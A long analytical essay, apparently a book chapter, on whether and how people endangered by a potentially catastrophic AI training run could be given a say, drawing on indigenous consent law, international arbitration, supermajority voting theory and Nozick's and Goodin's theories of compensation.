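A group with its own way of making decisions can answer once for all its members, which avoids most of the arithmetic. Some countries let a town refuse a nuclear waste site, for example. The idea has gone furthest in the law on indigenous peoples. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, by 143 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Several of its articles refer to "free, prior and informed consent", including one that forbids governments to relocate indigenous peoples without it. Three others bear more closely on the training run:

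- Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures that may affect indigenous peoples. Governments must first consult them in good faith in order to obtain their consent.
- Article 29 covers hazardous materials. Governments must take effective measures to ensure that nobody stores or dumps these on indigenous peoples' land without their consent.
- Article 32 covers projects that affect their land or resources, particularly mining and the use of water. Governments must again consult them in order to obtain their consent.

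Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives those peoples a veto. Articles 19 and 32 require governments to consult them in order to obtain their consent. On one reading, a government may proceed if it tries in good faith to get consent and fails. On another, consent means little if the government can proceed without it. Article 29 is much closer to a veto, because it makes consent a condition. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration, partly because they feared a veto, though all four later endorsed it. A UN workshop in 2005 said that the consent process may include the option of withholding consent, but did not elaborate. A UN special rapporteur later argued that people should not frame the debate around a veto. That may be good diplomacy, but it doesn't settle what happens when a people refuses consent.

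Judges gave part of the answer in the case of the Saramaka people of Suriname. The Saramaka, descendants of Africans who escaped slavery, have lived in the country's forests for centuries. The government granted companies concessions to log and mine there. It argued that the state owned the land and its resources, and that the Saramaka had only a privilege to use them, which in Hohfeld's terms would be a liberty. A Saramaka leader testified that his people owned everything "from the very top of the trees to the very deepest place" underground.

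In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the Saramaka had a right to own their territory together and to use the resources on which their way of life depended. The government could restrict this right by law for a legitimate purpose, if the restriction was necessary and proportionate and did not threaten their survival as a people. Before granting a concession, the government had to involve them from an early stage, guarantee them a reasonable share of the benefit and have independent experts assess the effects. For large projects with a major impact on their territory, it also had to obtain their consent, according to their own customs.

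Under the ruling, what kind of say people get depends on the size of the harm, which helps the woman's case. If a mine that could end one people's way of life needs that people's consent, a run that could end everyone's way of life seems to need at least as much. But the Saramaka's right comes from their long relationship with a particular territory, and it belongs to them as a people, so a single villager who opposed a mine could not stop it.

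The Saramaka's own land law includes a veto that fits her case better. Each clan manages its own land, and the others normally don't interfere. But a Saramaka leader told the Court that if a clan tried to sell its land, the other clans could stop the sale, because it would affect the lives of all Saramaka. Countries could similarly manage their own industries but let other countries block a project that endangers everyone.

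MacKay (2018) describes Suriname's "protracted non-compliance" with the judgment. *Development versus human rights* (2018), by an adviser to the Saramaka who also testified for them, claims that major projects throughout the Americas will now require consent. This claim is too broad because neither the United States nor Canada has accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

### Spain and Lake Lanoux

Governments have been unwilling to give their neighbours a similar power. Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, drains into the river Carol, which crosses into Spain. In the 1950s France planned to dam the lake, increase its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and send the water down another valley to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same amount of water to the Carol before the river reached Spanish farmers. Spain argued that France could not begin without Spain's agreement.

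The Arbitral Tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) ruled for France. The arbitrators reasoned that, on Spain's view, if the two governments failed to agree, France would lose the power to act in its own territory because of another state's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". They called this a "right of veto" and said they would need clear and convincing evidence before accepting one. The treaty between the two countries required France only to give notice of planned works, a rule its drafters would hardly have needed if they had wanted to require Spain's consent.

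France still had to negotiate in good faith. The tribunal said that a government could face sanctions if it broke off talks without good reason, caused abnormal delays, or systematically refused to consider the other side's interests. Under the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* of July 1958, the French electricity company had to return as much water as it diverted, which gave Spain most of the protection it needed without a veto.

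The ruling is a weak precedent for refusing a veto over the training run, because Spain had not clearly claimed that the works carried an abnormal risk. The Arbitral Tribunal also distinguished the case from one in which an upstream country seriously harms a downstream one by altering a river. If international law forbids such harm, a victim only has to prove that the harm is serious and does not need a veto.

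Another part of the ruling is worse for the woman. Spain worried that France could deliberately cut off the water. The arbitrators replied that the law does not presume bad faith, and that cutting off the water would hurt France's own farmers and invite reprisals. They also said that no rule stopped a state from acquiring the means to seriously injure its neighbour, provided it was pursuing legitimate interests. By this reasoning, a government may build a dangerous AI system much as it may build an army. But the reasoning applies better to weapons that people control than to the run, where the danger is that nobody will control the system.

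A state veto would also belong to the woman's government, which could trade it for cheap access to the model. The company could then truthfully say that her country had agreed.

### Humanity's consent and Europe's market

Some people make the claim on behalf of the whole species. Rost writes that prominent researchers consider it an impermissible imposition to develop superintelligence without "explicit humanity-wide consent", and cites two works from 2025. One is an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Rost's reference list titles it *Keep the future human: ASI without humanity's consent is theft*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence, but it is better known under a subtitle about closing the gates to such systems. The other is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The objection in its title is that superintelligence would kill everyone. If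 so, the missing consent is hardly the main thing wrong with building it, and a vote in favour would not make it acceptable to those who voted no.

The comparison with theft is more useful when the risk is small and the benefit large. A thief wrongs the owner even if he leaves something more valuable behind, and the company similarly takes a decision that isn't its to take. But taking something isn't theft if the owner agrees, and humanity has no obvious way to agree. If everyone must consent, some people have already refused. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published a statement against superintelligence in 2025 that had more than 133,000 signatures by the time Rost wrote. If every state must consent, dictators would answer for their subjects. If a majority is enough, the minority has been outvoted but hasn't consented. The statement's signatories ask for "strong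 public buy-in", which is vaguer but possible.

No government can veto a training run in another country, but regulators in a large market can keep the resulting model from being sold there. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model in Europe, or to have it withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can do this only on certain grounds, and the company can challenge the decision in court, so this power is less than a full veto even over European sales.

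Restricting sales in Europe could still stop some training runs by making them unprofitable. Suppose a run costs $8 billion and the company expects $10 billion in sales. If a quarter of those sales would be in Europe, losing them leaves $7.5 billion, and the company should cancel. If Europe's share is 15%, the company still expects $8.5 billion and has a reason to go ahead. The restriction works only if the company expects it before training starts. It doesn't work on a company that wants the model mainly for its own research, or for a government that will pay whatever it costs. And if a run does go ahead, it could kill everyone before the company has anything to sell, which is before the restriction would take effect.

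## Supermajorities for decisions that cannot be undone

A simple majority can outvote the woman, and a veto for every person would amount to a ban on the training run. A supermajority rule lies between the two. It requires a larger share of the vote than a simple majority, often two thirds or three quarters, so a large enough minority can block a decision. In the earlier example, 30% of people faced the danger of the run but could not afford the medicines. If approval required two thirds of the vote, they would still lose by 70 to 30, but if it required three quarters, they could stop the run.

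As List recounts in *What is special about the proportion?* (2003), Rousseau thought that the more serious a decision was, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. He mentioned three quarters for legislation and two thirds for matters of state, but said these were only examples.

### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, ask which rule a self-interested person would choose before she knew what decisions would come up. External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that others make against her interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, where she can block any decision that would harm her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first, since a group can replace anyone who demands too much, but steeply near unanimity,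 when holding out becomes profitable. She should choose the rule with the lowest sum of external and decision costs.

Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as curves without numbers, but a simple example shows how the best rule changes with the harm. Let *q* be the share of people who must agree, *H* the harm she expects if any one person can act for the group, and *D* the cost of one person making the decision. Suppose the external cost is *H*(1 − *q*) and the decision cost is *D*/(1 − *q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. The total is lowest when

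*q* = 1 − √(*D*/*H*)

If *H* is four times *D*, half the group should have to agree. If it is nine times *D*, two thirds should have to agree, and if it is 100 times *D*, 90% should. Other curves would give other percentages, but a greater harm would still justify a higher threshold.

Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about one half as a voting threshold, and write that 51% "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent". They expect a person to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could do them severe damage. Their example is a zoning board that may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before it changes what an owner may do with a piece of land.

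Their reasoning depends on people not knowing which side of future decisions they will be on. They admit that it breaks down in a society where one group has a lasting advantage and knows it. The AI executive already knows that he will gain far more from a successful run than the woman will, so he would prefer a lower threshold than she would. The two of them could disagree about the threshold as much as they disagree about the run.

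### When a simple majority is best

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor argued in 1969 that one half is a special threshold. If there are no factions, so that any two voters are as likely to disagree as to agree, simple majority rule gives each voter the best possible chance of being on the winning side, as Goodin and List explain in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003).

Suppose that three people are each equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of one another. Under majority rule, each of them gets the result she wants 75% of the time. If the proposal needs all three votes, this falls to 62.5%, because one opponent can block a proposal that the other two support.

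The Rae-Taylor result concerns how often a voter loses, but not how much. Suppose an unwanted yes harms each of the three people *L* times as much as an unwanted no. Under majority rule, each person has a 1 in 8 chance of an unwanted yes and the same chance of an unwanted no, so her expected loss is (*L* + 1)/8. Unanimity removes the unwanted yes but raises the chance of an unwanted no to 3 in 8, so it is better for her whenever *L* is more than 2. *L* can easily be much larger than that when the harm is irreversible. A vote on extinction could also be people's last, while the Rae-Taylor result suits people who will vote many times.

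Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, study a wider range of cases in which nothing favours either option in advance. They find that majority rule often gives people the best prospects, but that other rules can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. A choice between starting a run and postponing it isn't one of these cases, because people can undo only the postponement.

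Majority voting can be worse than not voting. Suppose a proposal gives two people a gain of 1 each and a third person a loss of 5. It passes by two votes to one, and the group loses 3 overall. Chebotarev (2024) discusses a paradox called the "pit of losses", in which most proposals are bad for a society and majority decisions leave people worse off on average than rejecting everything without a vote. He also shows that when conditions are good, accepting everything can do better than majority voting. Much of the argument about AI is about which of these conditions we are in, which a voting rule can't settle.

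### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development could not be undone. If people will later learn more about the costs and benefits, leaving the area alone has an extra value, which economists call option value, because they can still develop it then. Even someone who doesn't mind taking risks should count this value.

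Suppose a year of research would reveal for certain whether the training run would kill everyone. Waiting for the answer would save the woman the two weeks of life expectancy she would otherwise lose from the run. As with a court's review of the run, some people would die waiting and miss the extra month of life. Over a year, that loss averages about six hours across everyone alive, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. But if the researchers learned nothing, people would lose the six hours without any benefit.

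The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies similar reasoning to catastrophes and argues that it can be worth paying extra to keep options open. He also warns that both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. An 80-year-old who dies during a long delay has permanently lost her chance at the medicines. But the people who outlive the delay can still change their minds about the run, while an extinction would leave nobody to reconsider it.

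### How large the majority should be

It is possible to calculate a threshold if a vote is a way of finding out the truth. Suppose going ahead is either right or wrong, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of judging correctly, where *p* is more than one half. Let π be the probability, before the vote, that going ahead is right. Let *L* now be the cost of wrongly approving the run divided by the cost of wrongly refusing it. The threshold follows in four steps:

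1. Before anyone votes, the odds that going ahead is right are π/(1 − π).
2. A yes vote is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if going ahead is right as if it is wrong. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds by that amount, and each no vote divides them by it.
3. If *k* of the *n* voters say yes, *n* − *k* say no, so the votes together multiply the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power 2*k* − *n*.
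4. Approval is worthwhile only if the resulting odds are greater than *L*.

The voters should therefore approve the run only if

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*) > *L*(1 − π)/π

In the table, *p* is 0.6 and π is 0.5. The last column gives the chance that the voters would approve a run that was right.

| Voters | *L* | Yes votes needed | Share of the vote | Chance of approving a right run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
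| 101 | 1 | 51 | 50.5% | 98% |
| 101 | 1,000 | 60 | 59.4% | 59% |
| 101 | 1,000,000 | 68 | 67.3% | 8% |
| 10,001 | 1,000,000 | 5,018 | 50.2% | Almost 100% |

A higher threshold matters more if supporters can keep calling votes. Suppose a run should not go ahead, and 101 voters judge it afresh each year. Under a simple majority rule, the chance that they approve it is about 2% in any one year and 19% over ten years. If approval needs 60 votes, the chance over ten years is less than 0.1%. In practice, the voters would probably repeat some of their earlier mistakes, so the votes would not be fully independent.

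The result also depends heavily on π and *L*. If the training run is wrong only when it would kill everyone, π is 0.999. Someone who counts only her own years of life would compare losing forty years with missing one month, which makes *L* about 480. The right-hand side of the formula is then less than one, and a simple majority is more than enough. But if extinction is a million times as bad as a mistaken refusal, perhaps because it also prevents every later generation, the run needs 60 of 101 votes. Specialists can help estimate π, but voters will disagree about *L* because it is a value judgement.

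### Margins, percentages and shared mistakes

The formula uses the margin between yes and no votes, not the percentage. List compares a jury that votes 10 to 2 with an assembly that votes 504 to 496. Both margins are eight, so if the voters are equally accurate, both majorities are equally likely to be right. Each no vote cancels one yes vote, which leaves the same amount of evidence in both cases.

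It is usually wrong to trust an assembly that is almost evenly split. If 10,001 people each had a 60% chance of judging correctly, about 6,000 would vote for a run if it was right to go ahead, and about 4,000 if it was wrong. A result of 5,018 votes in favor would be extremely unlikely in either case. Anyone who saw it should suspect that the voters were barely better than chance or had copied one another, rather than treat the vote as million-to-one evidence for the run.

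A fixed percentage has the opposite fault. List shows that if the share of the vote required is higher than each voter's chance of being right, a large electorate will almost never approve a proposal, even when it should. For example, if voters are right 60% of the time, a worldwide vote requiring a two-thirds majority would reject nearly every proposal.

The percentage in favour matters again when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,100 voters fall into 101 groups of 100, and each group copies a different newspaper, so there are only 101 independent judgements. If *L* is 1,000,000, 68 of the newspapers must be in favour, or 6,800 votes (67%). The share would still be 67% if each newspaper had ten million readers. List finds that the percentage can be a reliable guide only if voters become less accurate in a particular way as the group grows. Larger groups then no longer come ever closer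 to certainty.

If all the voters rely on one source, no majority threshold can make their decision more reliable than that source. Suppose they all judge the run from the company's safety report, which has a 95% chance of being right. Starting from even odds, a unanimous vote could not raise the odds above 19 to 1, far short of 1,000 to 1. Five independent investigations, each 95% reliable, would raise them to about 2.5 million to 1 if they all agreed. Independent evidence therefore matters more for a decision like this than adding a few percentage points to the required majority.

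### Objections to supermajorities

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, only simple majority rule meets four conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible pattern of votes.
- It counts every voter equally.
- It treats both options alike.
- It responds to votes in the right direction, so that if there is a tie, one changed vote breaks it.

An ordinary supermajority rule fails the third condition, because one option needs far fewer votes to win than the other. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many* (2013), objects that this gives more weight to the judgement of people who prefer the status quo, and often helps minorities who are already powerful. She would rather make majorities slow down and deliberate than let minorities defeat them. The political scientist Steffen Ganghof argues that if democracy starts from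 equality, and people reasonably disagree about any departure from it, majority rule wins by default.

The bias can be larger than the required vote ratio. Under a two-thirds rule, supporters need twice as many votes as opponents to win. But according to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, in a large election where voting is voluntary and takes some effort, the rule in effect gives opponents' preferences four times the weight of supporters'.

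Supermajorities can also entrench a decision. If this year's legislators ban such runs by a simple majority but require two thirds to lift the ban, they bind later voters who never agreed to it. This objection is fair for most laws but weaker here, because a run that killed everyone would leave no later generations to decide anything. Legislators could also have the ban expire after ten years unless they renewed it.

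Goodin and List defend supermajorities but acknowledge their drawbacks. They prove that no rule can at once treat both options alike, avoid a tie whenever one side has more votes, and let a minority block decisions either way. Simple majority rule doesn't let a minority block decisions, and the usual supermajority rule doesn't treat the options alike. Goodin and List also explore a symmetrical rule that requires the same large majority for each option, though often neither will reach it.

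Their example is a drug for a mild complaint. The state might approve the drug if it is 90% certain that it works, ban it if it is 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without official approval. A similar middle course for AI could be to permit a smaller run while research continues. But the choice of middle course still favours one side. In Ukraine's 1994 elections, for example, candidates needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Low turnout left many seats empty, which helped the Communist Party.

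Leaving the matter to a lower level of government can settle such ties, and this works well for many policies within a federation. For the training run, however, it would return the decision to the company's own country, where the woman has no vote.

Goodin and List's other suggestion is more useful to her. Suppose more than two thirds of voters agree that no company may take more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone, and more than two thirds also agree that this run exceeds that limit. More than a third must then accept both statements, so fewer than two thirds can oppose a ban. A court could infer that the run is forbidden without overruling a two-thirds majority. The required majority rises as the reasoning involves more steps, and for eight propositions it is more than seven eighths.

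### A minority's right to delay

A minority can also be given the power to delay a decision but not to block it. *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009) proposes that when a law might seriously harm future generations, one third of the legislature could delay it until after the next election or force a referendum on it one to two years later. They would first have to present a credible case that the law was dangerous. Opponents of the delay would then have to rebut that case, in court if necessary.

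Legislators might use these rights against any law they disliked. Ekeli replies that they would have to justify themselves in public and that voters could punish abuse. In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016), he adds that the court could refuse a delay if it suspected a strategic motive. Because the majority can still pass the law eventually, the proposal avoids much of Schwartzberg's objection to supermajorities.

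The right to delay has a serious gap for AI because it applies only to new laws. If a company can start a training run without a new law, the minority has nothing to delay. But a third of the legislators could delay a bill to ban the run by arguing that future people would lose the medicines. Ekeli expects disputes of this kind, and imagines a majority that supports nuclear energy to limit global warming and a minority that fears its dangers. To protect the woman, the right to delay would have to cover permission for training runs as well as laws, and somebody would first have to require companies to get that permission.

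### The choice of default

At present, a company can generally start a training run unless a government stops it. Adding a supermajority rule to that arrangement would protect the company. The table shows what a two-thirds rule does under each default.

| | Runs may start unless two thirds vote to stop them | Runs may not start unless two thirds vote to allow them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% want to stop the run | It starts | It does not start |
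| 60% want to allow the run | It starts | It does not start |
| Who can win with 40% of the vote | Supporters of the run | Opponents of the run |

In the first two rows, the outcome depends on the default, whatever the public thinks. The US Congress already works like the middle column. The Senate needs three fifths of its members to close debate on most bills, so 41 senators can usually keep a ban from reaching a vote. People who want a higher bar for dangerous runs could easily make those runs harder to stop by asking only for larger majorities.

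This also changes how Buchanan and Tullock's argument applies. In their zoning example, the existing restriction protects the neighbours, so a demanding rule helps them. Where people are free to harm one another until the group agrees to stop them, too demanding a rule lets the harm continue. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, describes failing to act together as failing to remove an external cost.

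Goodin and List put the burden of proof on anyone who wants one option to win by default. Criminal courts can justify making acquittal the default because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The company might appeal to a presumption that people may do as they like with their own property, but that presumption is much weaker when doing so puts other people's lives at risk.

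In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue on legal grounds for the opposite default. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if the delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate would not by itself require governments to forbid every run that lacks a supermajority.

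A company has less reason to resolve doubts about safety if it may proceed in the meantime. If it needed permission first, it would have to produce convincing evidence, though its critics would then gain from prolonging the doubt. Requiring permission seems better when the danger is irreversible, partly because the company knows more about its own system than its critics do. But this works only if governments can enforce it, and the delay would harm people like the 80-year-old most.

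### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Because both conditions must be met, either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place by withholding agreement. But the statement does not define "broad" or "strong", or specify which scientists and which public would have to agree. Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

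Scientists are still some way from a consensus. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That result would not meet a requirement that two thirds of researchers rule out such a catastrophe. They might still agree that a particular design was safe. But if most of the specialists worked for AI companies or relied on the same few tests, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent specialists.

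Opinion polls are a crude measure of public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults at about the same time as the statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who might accept superintelligence one day with people who never would.

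Taken at face value, 64% is a clear majority but slightly short of two thirds. If a ban needed two thirds of the vote, it would narrowly fail and development would continue, whereas if development needed two thirds, it would fail by a wide margin. The same survey could therefore support opposite policies, depending on which option had to meet the threshold. A sample of 2,000 also has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so if the decision were based on a poll, the result could depend on who happened to answer.

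The respondents were also thinking about superintelligence as it looked in 2025, when scientists did not agree that anyone could control it. Under the statement, they would be asked for their support only after scientists did agree, and opinion might be quite different by then. A referendum on a specific proposal would be a better test, especially if voters could first hear from independent investigators.

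An American majority would still give the woman no say. A worldwide measure would have to count people or countries. Counting only countries would give Tuvalu as much weight as India, while counting only people would let a few very large countries outweigh most of the others. For some decisions, the draft constitution for the European Union required the support of two thirds of the member states, representing at least three fifths of the population. A similar rule could apply to lifting a worldwide ban, although governments might cast their countries' votes without consulting their people.

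Public support can also be temporary, and people could not take back their consent once a superintelligence existed. Voters might therefore have to approve the end of the ban twice, several years apart, much as Ekeli would delay a law until after an election. The interval would give them time to learn from smaller systems, and the second vote would need only a simple majority if the ban stayed in force until then.

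## Compensation for risk and for harm

However large the majority that approves the training run, some people will have voted against it and will still face the danger. The company could pay them, and under a liability rule it would not need their agreement. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks why people should not be allowed to do whatever they like to one another as long as they pay compensation.

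### Why payment does not replace permission

Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary around her, which someone crosses by breaking her arm or taking her car. Compensation is full if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the crossing. Nozick gives several reasons to forbid some crossings even when the victim is fully compensated, though it isn't obvious what she could still complain about.

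Full compensation gives the whole gain to the person who crosses another's boundary. Suppose a company would pay up to $5,000 for a woman's permission, and she would accept anything over $1,000. If they bargained, they would settle somewhere in between. If the company may act first and compensate her afterwards, it pays $1,000 and keeps the other $4,000. A court could try to award the price they would have agreed on, but Nozick thinks bargaining is the best way to discover it.

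Paying more than full compensation causes a different problem when people vote. *Freezeout, Compensation Rules and Voting Equilibria* (At, Béal and Morand, 2013) models a buyer who needs a qualified majority of owners to accept an offer. A court then decides what to pay the owners who refused. Suppose ten owners each have property worth $1 million to them, the buyer's project would be worth $20 million, and six owners must accept. If the court awards those who refused $1 million each, the project goes ahead and the buyer takes the entire gain. If it awards them $2 million each, every owner is tempted to vote no and let the others approve the sale. In the model, each owner then votes yes with a probability of 60%, and the project succeeds only 63% of the time.

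In this model, even giving every owner a veto doesn't secure them a share of the gain. The buyer makes each owner a single final offer of $1 million, and they all accept because refusing would gain them nothing. To get more, they would need to be able to make counter-offers.

Nozick's second reason is fear. A man who hears that his neighbour received $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger warns the man that he might break his arm next month, and promises him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger also compensates his victims for their fear, people who were afraid but never hurt receive nothing. Having a car taken for a month with full compensation is different, because hardly anyone would dread it.

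This argument only partly fits the training run. A company could avoid frightening people by keeping the run secret, but that would hardly make the run more acceptable. Nozick's reply to a similar suggestion is that people who know they live under a system that permits secret crossings will be afraid anyway. But he wonders in a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could compensate people with tranquillisers instead of money. If that seems an absurd way to settle the woman's complaint, her complaint must be about more than fear.

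Nozick briefly makes the point that matters most for extinction, which is that some injuries can't be compensated. A rule that permits such injuries on condition of payment therefore in effect forbids them. Even when compensation is possible, the person who owes it may not have the money.

Sometimes nobody can get a victim's consent beforehand, because the victim can't be identified in advance or can't be asked, like someone in a monastery under a vow of silence. Nozick would allow some acts that cross a person's boundaries in such cases if their benefits are great, they don't cause general fear and the people responsible pay compensation. He admits that this doesn't draw a precise line.

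The law can prohibit a risky act, require payment to the people it actually harms, or require payment to everyone it endangers, including those it never harms. For risks of death, Nozick describes a way to turn payment for harm into payment for risk. Suppose the law awards $10 million to the estate of anyone a company kills. A woman the company endangers can't spend that money once she is dead, but she could sell the right to it today. If her chance of being killed is 1 in 1,000, a buyer who holds many such rights might pay her nearly $10,000.

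The scheme could work for a factory that occasionally kills a neighbour, but it fails for the training run. If the run killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect compensation, so the right to it is worth nothing today.

### Compensating people for a prohibition

Forbidding a risky act can also harm people. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, Nozick thinks they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is a normal and important part of life. In Nozick's view, they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer whose unusually dangerous process they forbid. The manufacturer loses his most profitable option, but he can still earn a living as others do.

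By this test, governments could forbid the run without paying the company, and the company could not charge people for leaving them alone. Nozick compares this kind of exchange to a protection racket, whose customers are no better off than if the racketeers had never existed.

The 80-year-old is a harder case. A ban might take away her best chance of a longer life, but Nozick's principle doesn't cover her, because it applies to people who are forbidden to act and she had no plans to train a model. Still, she may lose far more than the company does. If younger people want a ban for their own protection, they have some reason to compensate her, for example by spending more on research into the diseases of old age.

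Nozick says he is "not completely comfortable" using a principle whose details he has not worked out. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's treatment of risky acts "radically mistaken". Jared Warren argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) that Nozick's case for a minimal state fails at every step. But the objections to taking first and paying later don't depend on Nozick's theory of the state.

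### Replacing means and replacing ends

Nozick's definition counts a person as fully compensated if she ends up equally well off in her own judgment, whatever form the compensation takes. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, argues that this conflates two kinds of compensation. One provides another means to the same ends, as when a man who has lost a leg gets an artificial one and can walk to work. The other offers a different satisfaction in place of the one lost, as when a widow is given a Mediterranean cruise. Even if she enjoyed the cruise so much that she felt as well off as before, her life would have changed direction without her choosing it.

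Goodin thinks only the first kind of compensation can justify deliberately imposing a loss that would otherwise be wrong. People organise their lives around particular plans, and forcing them to change those plans violates their autonomy even if the new ones are as good. Paying a fair price for an artist's irreplaceable painting doesn't excuse taking it without the artist's consent. When officials asked residents what they would accept to make way for a third London airport, 8% said they would not move at any price. The government might still have had good reasons to build the airport, but compensation would not have removed those residents' grounds for complaint.

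An economist would object that moving a person from one life to another does her no harm if she is indifferent between them. Goodin replies that she might have agreed to the change, but nobody asked her. He still wants to pay people for losses that money can't replace, as long as nobody treats the payment as a reason to cause those losses. It is right to give a dead soldier's widow £100,000, but wrong to use that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying.

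The company can't compensate the woman in either way after she dies, because she then has no ends for money to serve, but it can compensate her for risk while she is alive. If it paid for medical care that cut her chance of dying from other causes by 1 in 1,000, it would restore much of what the run took from her. But nothing the company could buy, including better medical care for everyone, would restore the chance that her children and her town will outlive her.

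### Payment after the harm

Paying after the event works best when the losses have a market price and somebody solvent is left to pay. Starting in the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to the end of 1931. The United States claimed about $2 million for later damage, and in 1938 an arbitral tribunal awarded it $78,000.

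In 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal held that no state may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also limited the smelter's emissions and provided for further payments if damage recurred. The limits probably mattered more to the farmers than the money did. The tribunal could set them because it was able to study years of damage first, which would be impossible after extinction.

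The Marshall Islanders also had a solvent payer, but they never received most of what they were awarded. The United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons in the islands. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, it provided $150 million in full settlement of all claims, and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands decided what people were owed. The Tribunal awarded more than $90 million for personal injuries and paid most of it. It also awarded more than $2 billion for damage to land, but paid only about $4 million of that before the money ran out. Islanders sued the United States for the rest, and American courts dismissed their cases. Most of the victims were alive and the American government could easily have afforded the awards, but the two governments had fixed the sum before the Tribunal measured the harm.

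The Price-Anderson Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1957, sets a limit on liability for a nuclear accident before one happens. The limit was originally $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. Today it is about $16 billion. The plant's own insurance covers the first $500 million, and the operators of all the country's large reactors share the rest. Victims of a serious accident generally don't have to prove that anyone was careless. But the Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion. After a disaster on that scale, Americans living near the plant would depend on Congress to vote more money. Some people who lived near planned reactors argued that the cap was unconstitutional, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against them.

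Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar bargain for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for the worst accidents, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. No other firm would be liable, and a cap on liability would keep the insurance affordable. Trout justifies the cap partly on the grounds that AI may benefit everyone. But the people exposed to the risk would bear any loss above the cap, in effect subsidising the developers, and most would never have agreed to this.

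### The price of a risk

If the company can't pay people after the disaster, it could pay them for the risk beforehand. Economists usually price small risks by what people will pay to avoid them. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American regulators use figures somewhat above $10 million. The table shows the risk multiplied by that value and by 8 billion people.

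| Risk of death for everyone | At $1 million per life | At $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 each, $800 billion in all | $1,000 each, $8 trillion in all |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 each, $8 trillion in all | $10,000 each, $80 trillion in all |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 each, $80 trillion in all | $100,000 each, $800 trillion in all |

The world produces goods and services worth roughly $120 trillion a year. The smallest bill in the table is less than 1% of that, and a group of rich companies could conceivably pay it. The largest equals nearly seven years of world output. The bill for the training run, with its risk of 1 in 1,000, is two thirds of a year's output at the higher value.

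These prices come from small risks and become meaningless for large ones. A person who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk would not accept $10 million for certain death. Suppose that no amount of money could make the woman's life more than 25% better than it is now. If she faces a chance *p* of death, the most the company can offer her, measured in lives like her present one, is

(1 − *p*) × 1.25

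Suppose money can make a person's life at most 25% better, and she will accept a risk of death only if the payment keeps the expected value of her life at least as high as before. If the risk is more than 20%, no payment is enough. At 19%, her life would have to become 23% better, which is close to that limit. But a 1 in 1,000 risk requires an improvement of only 0.1%, so a modest sum might well satisfy her.

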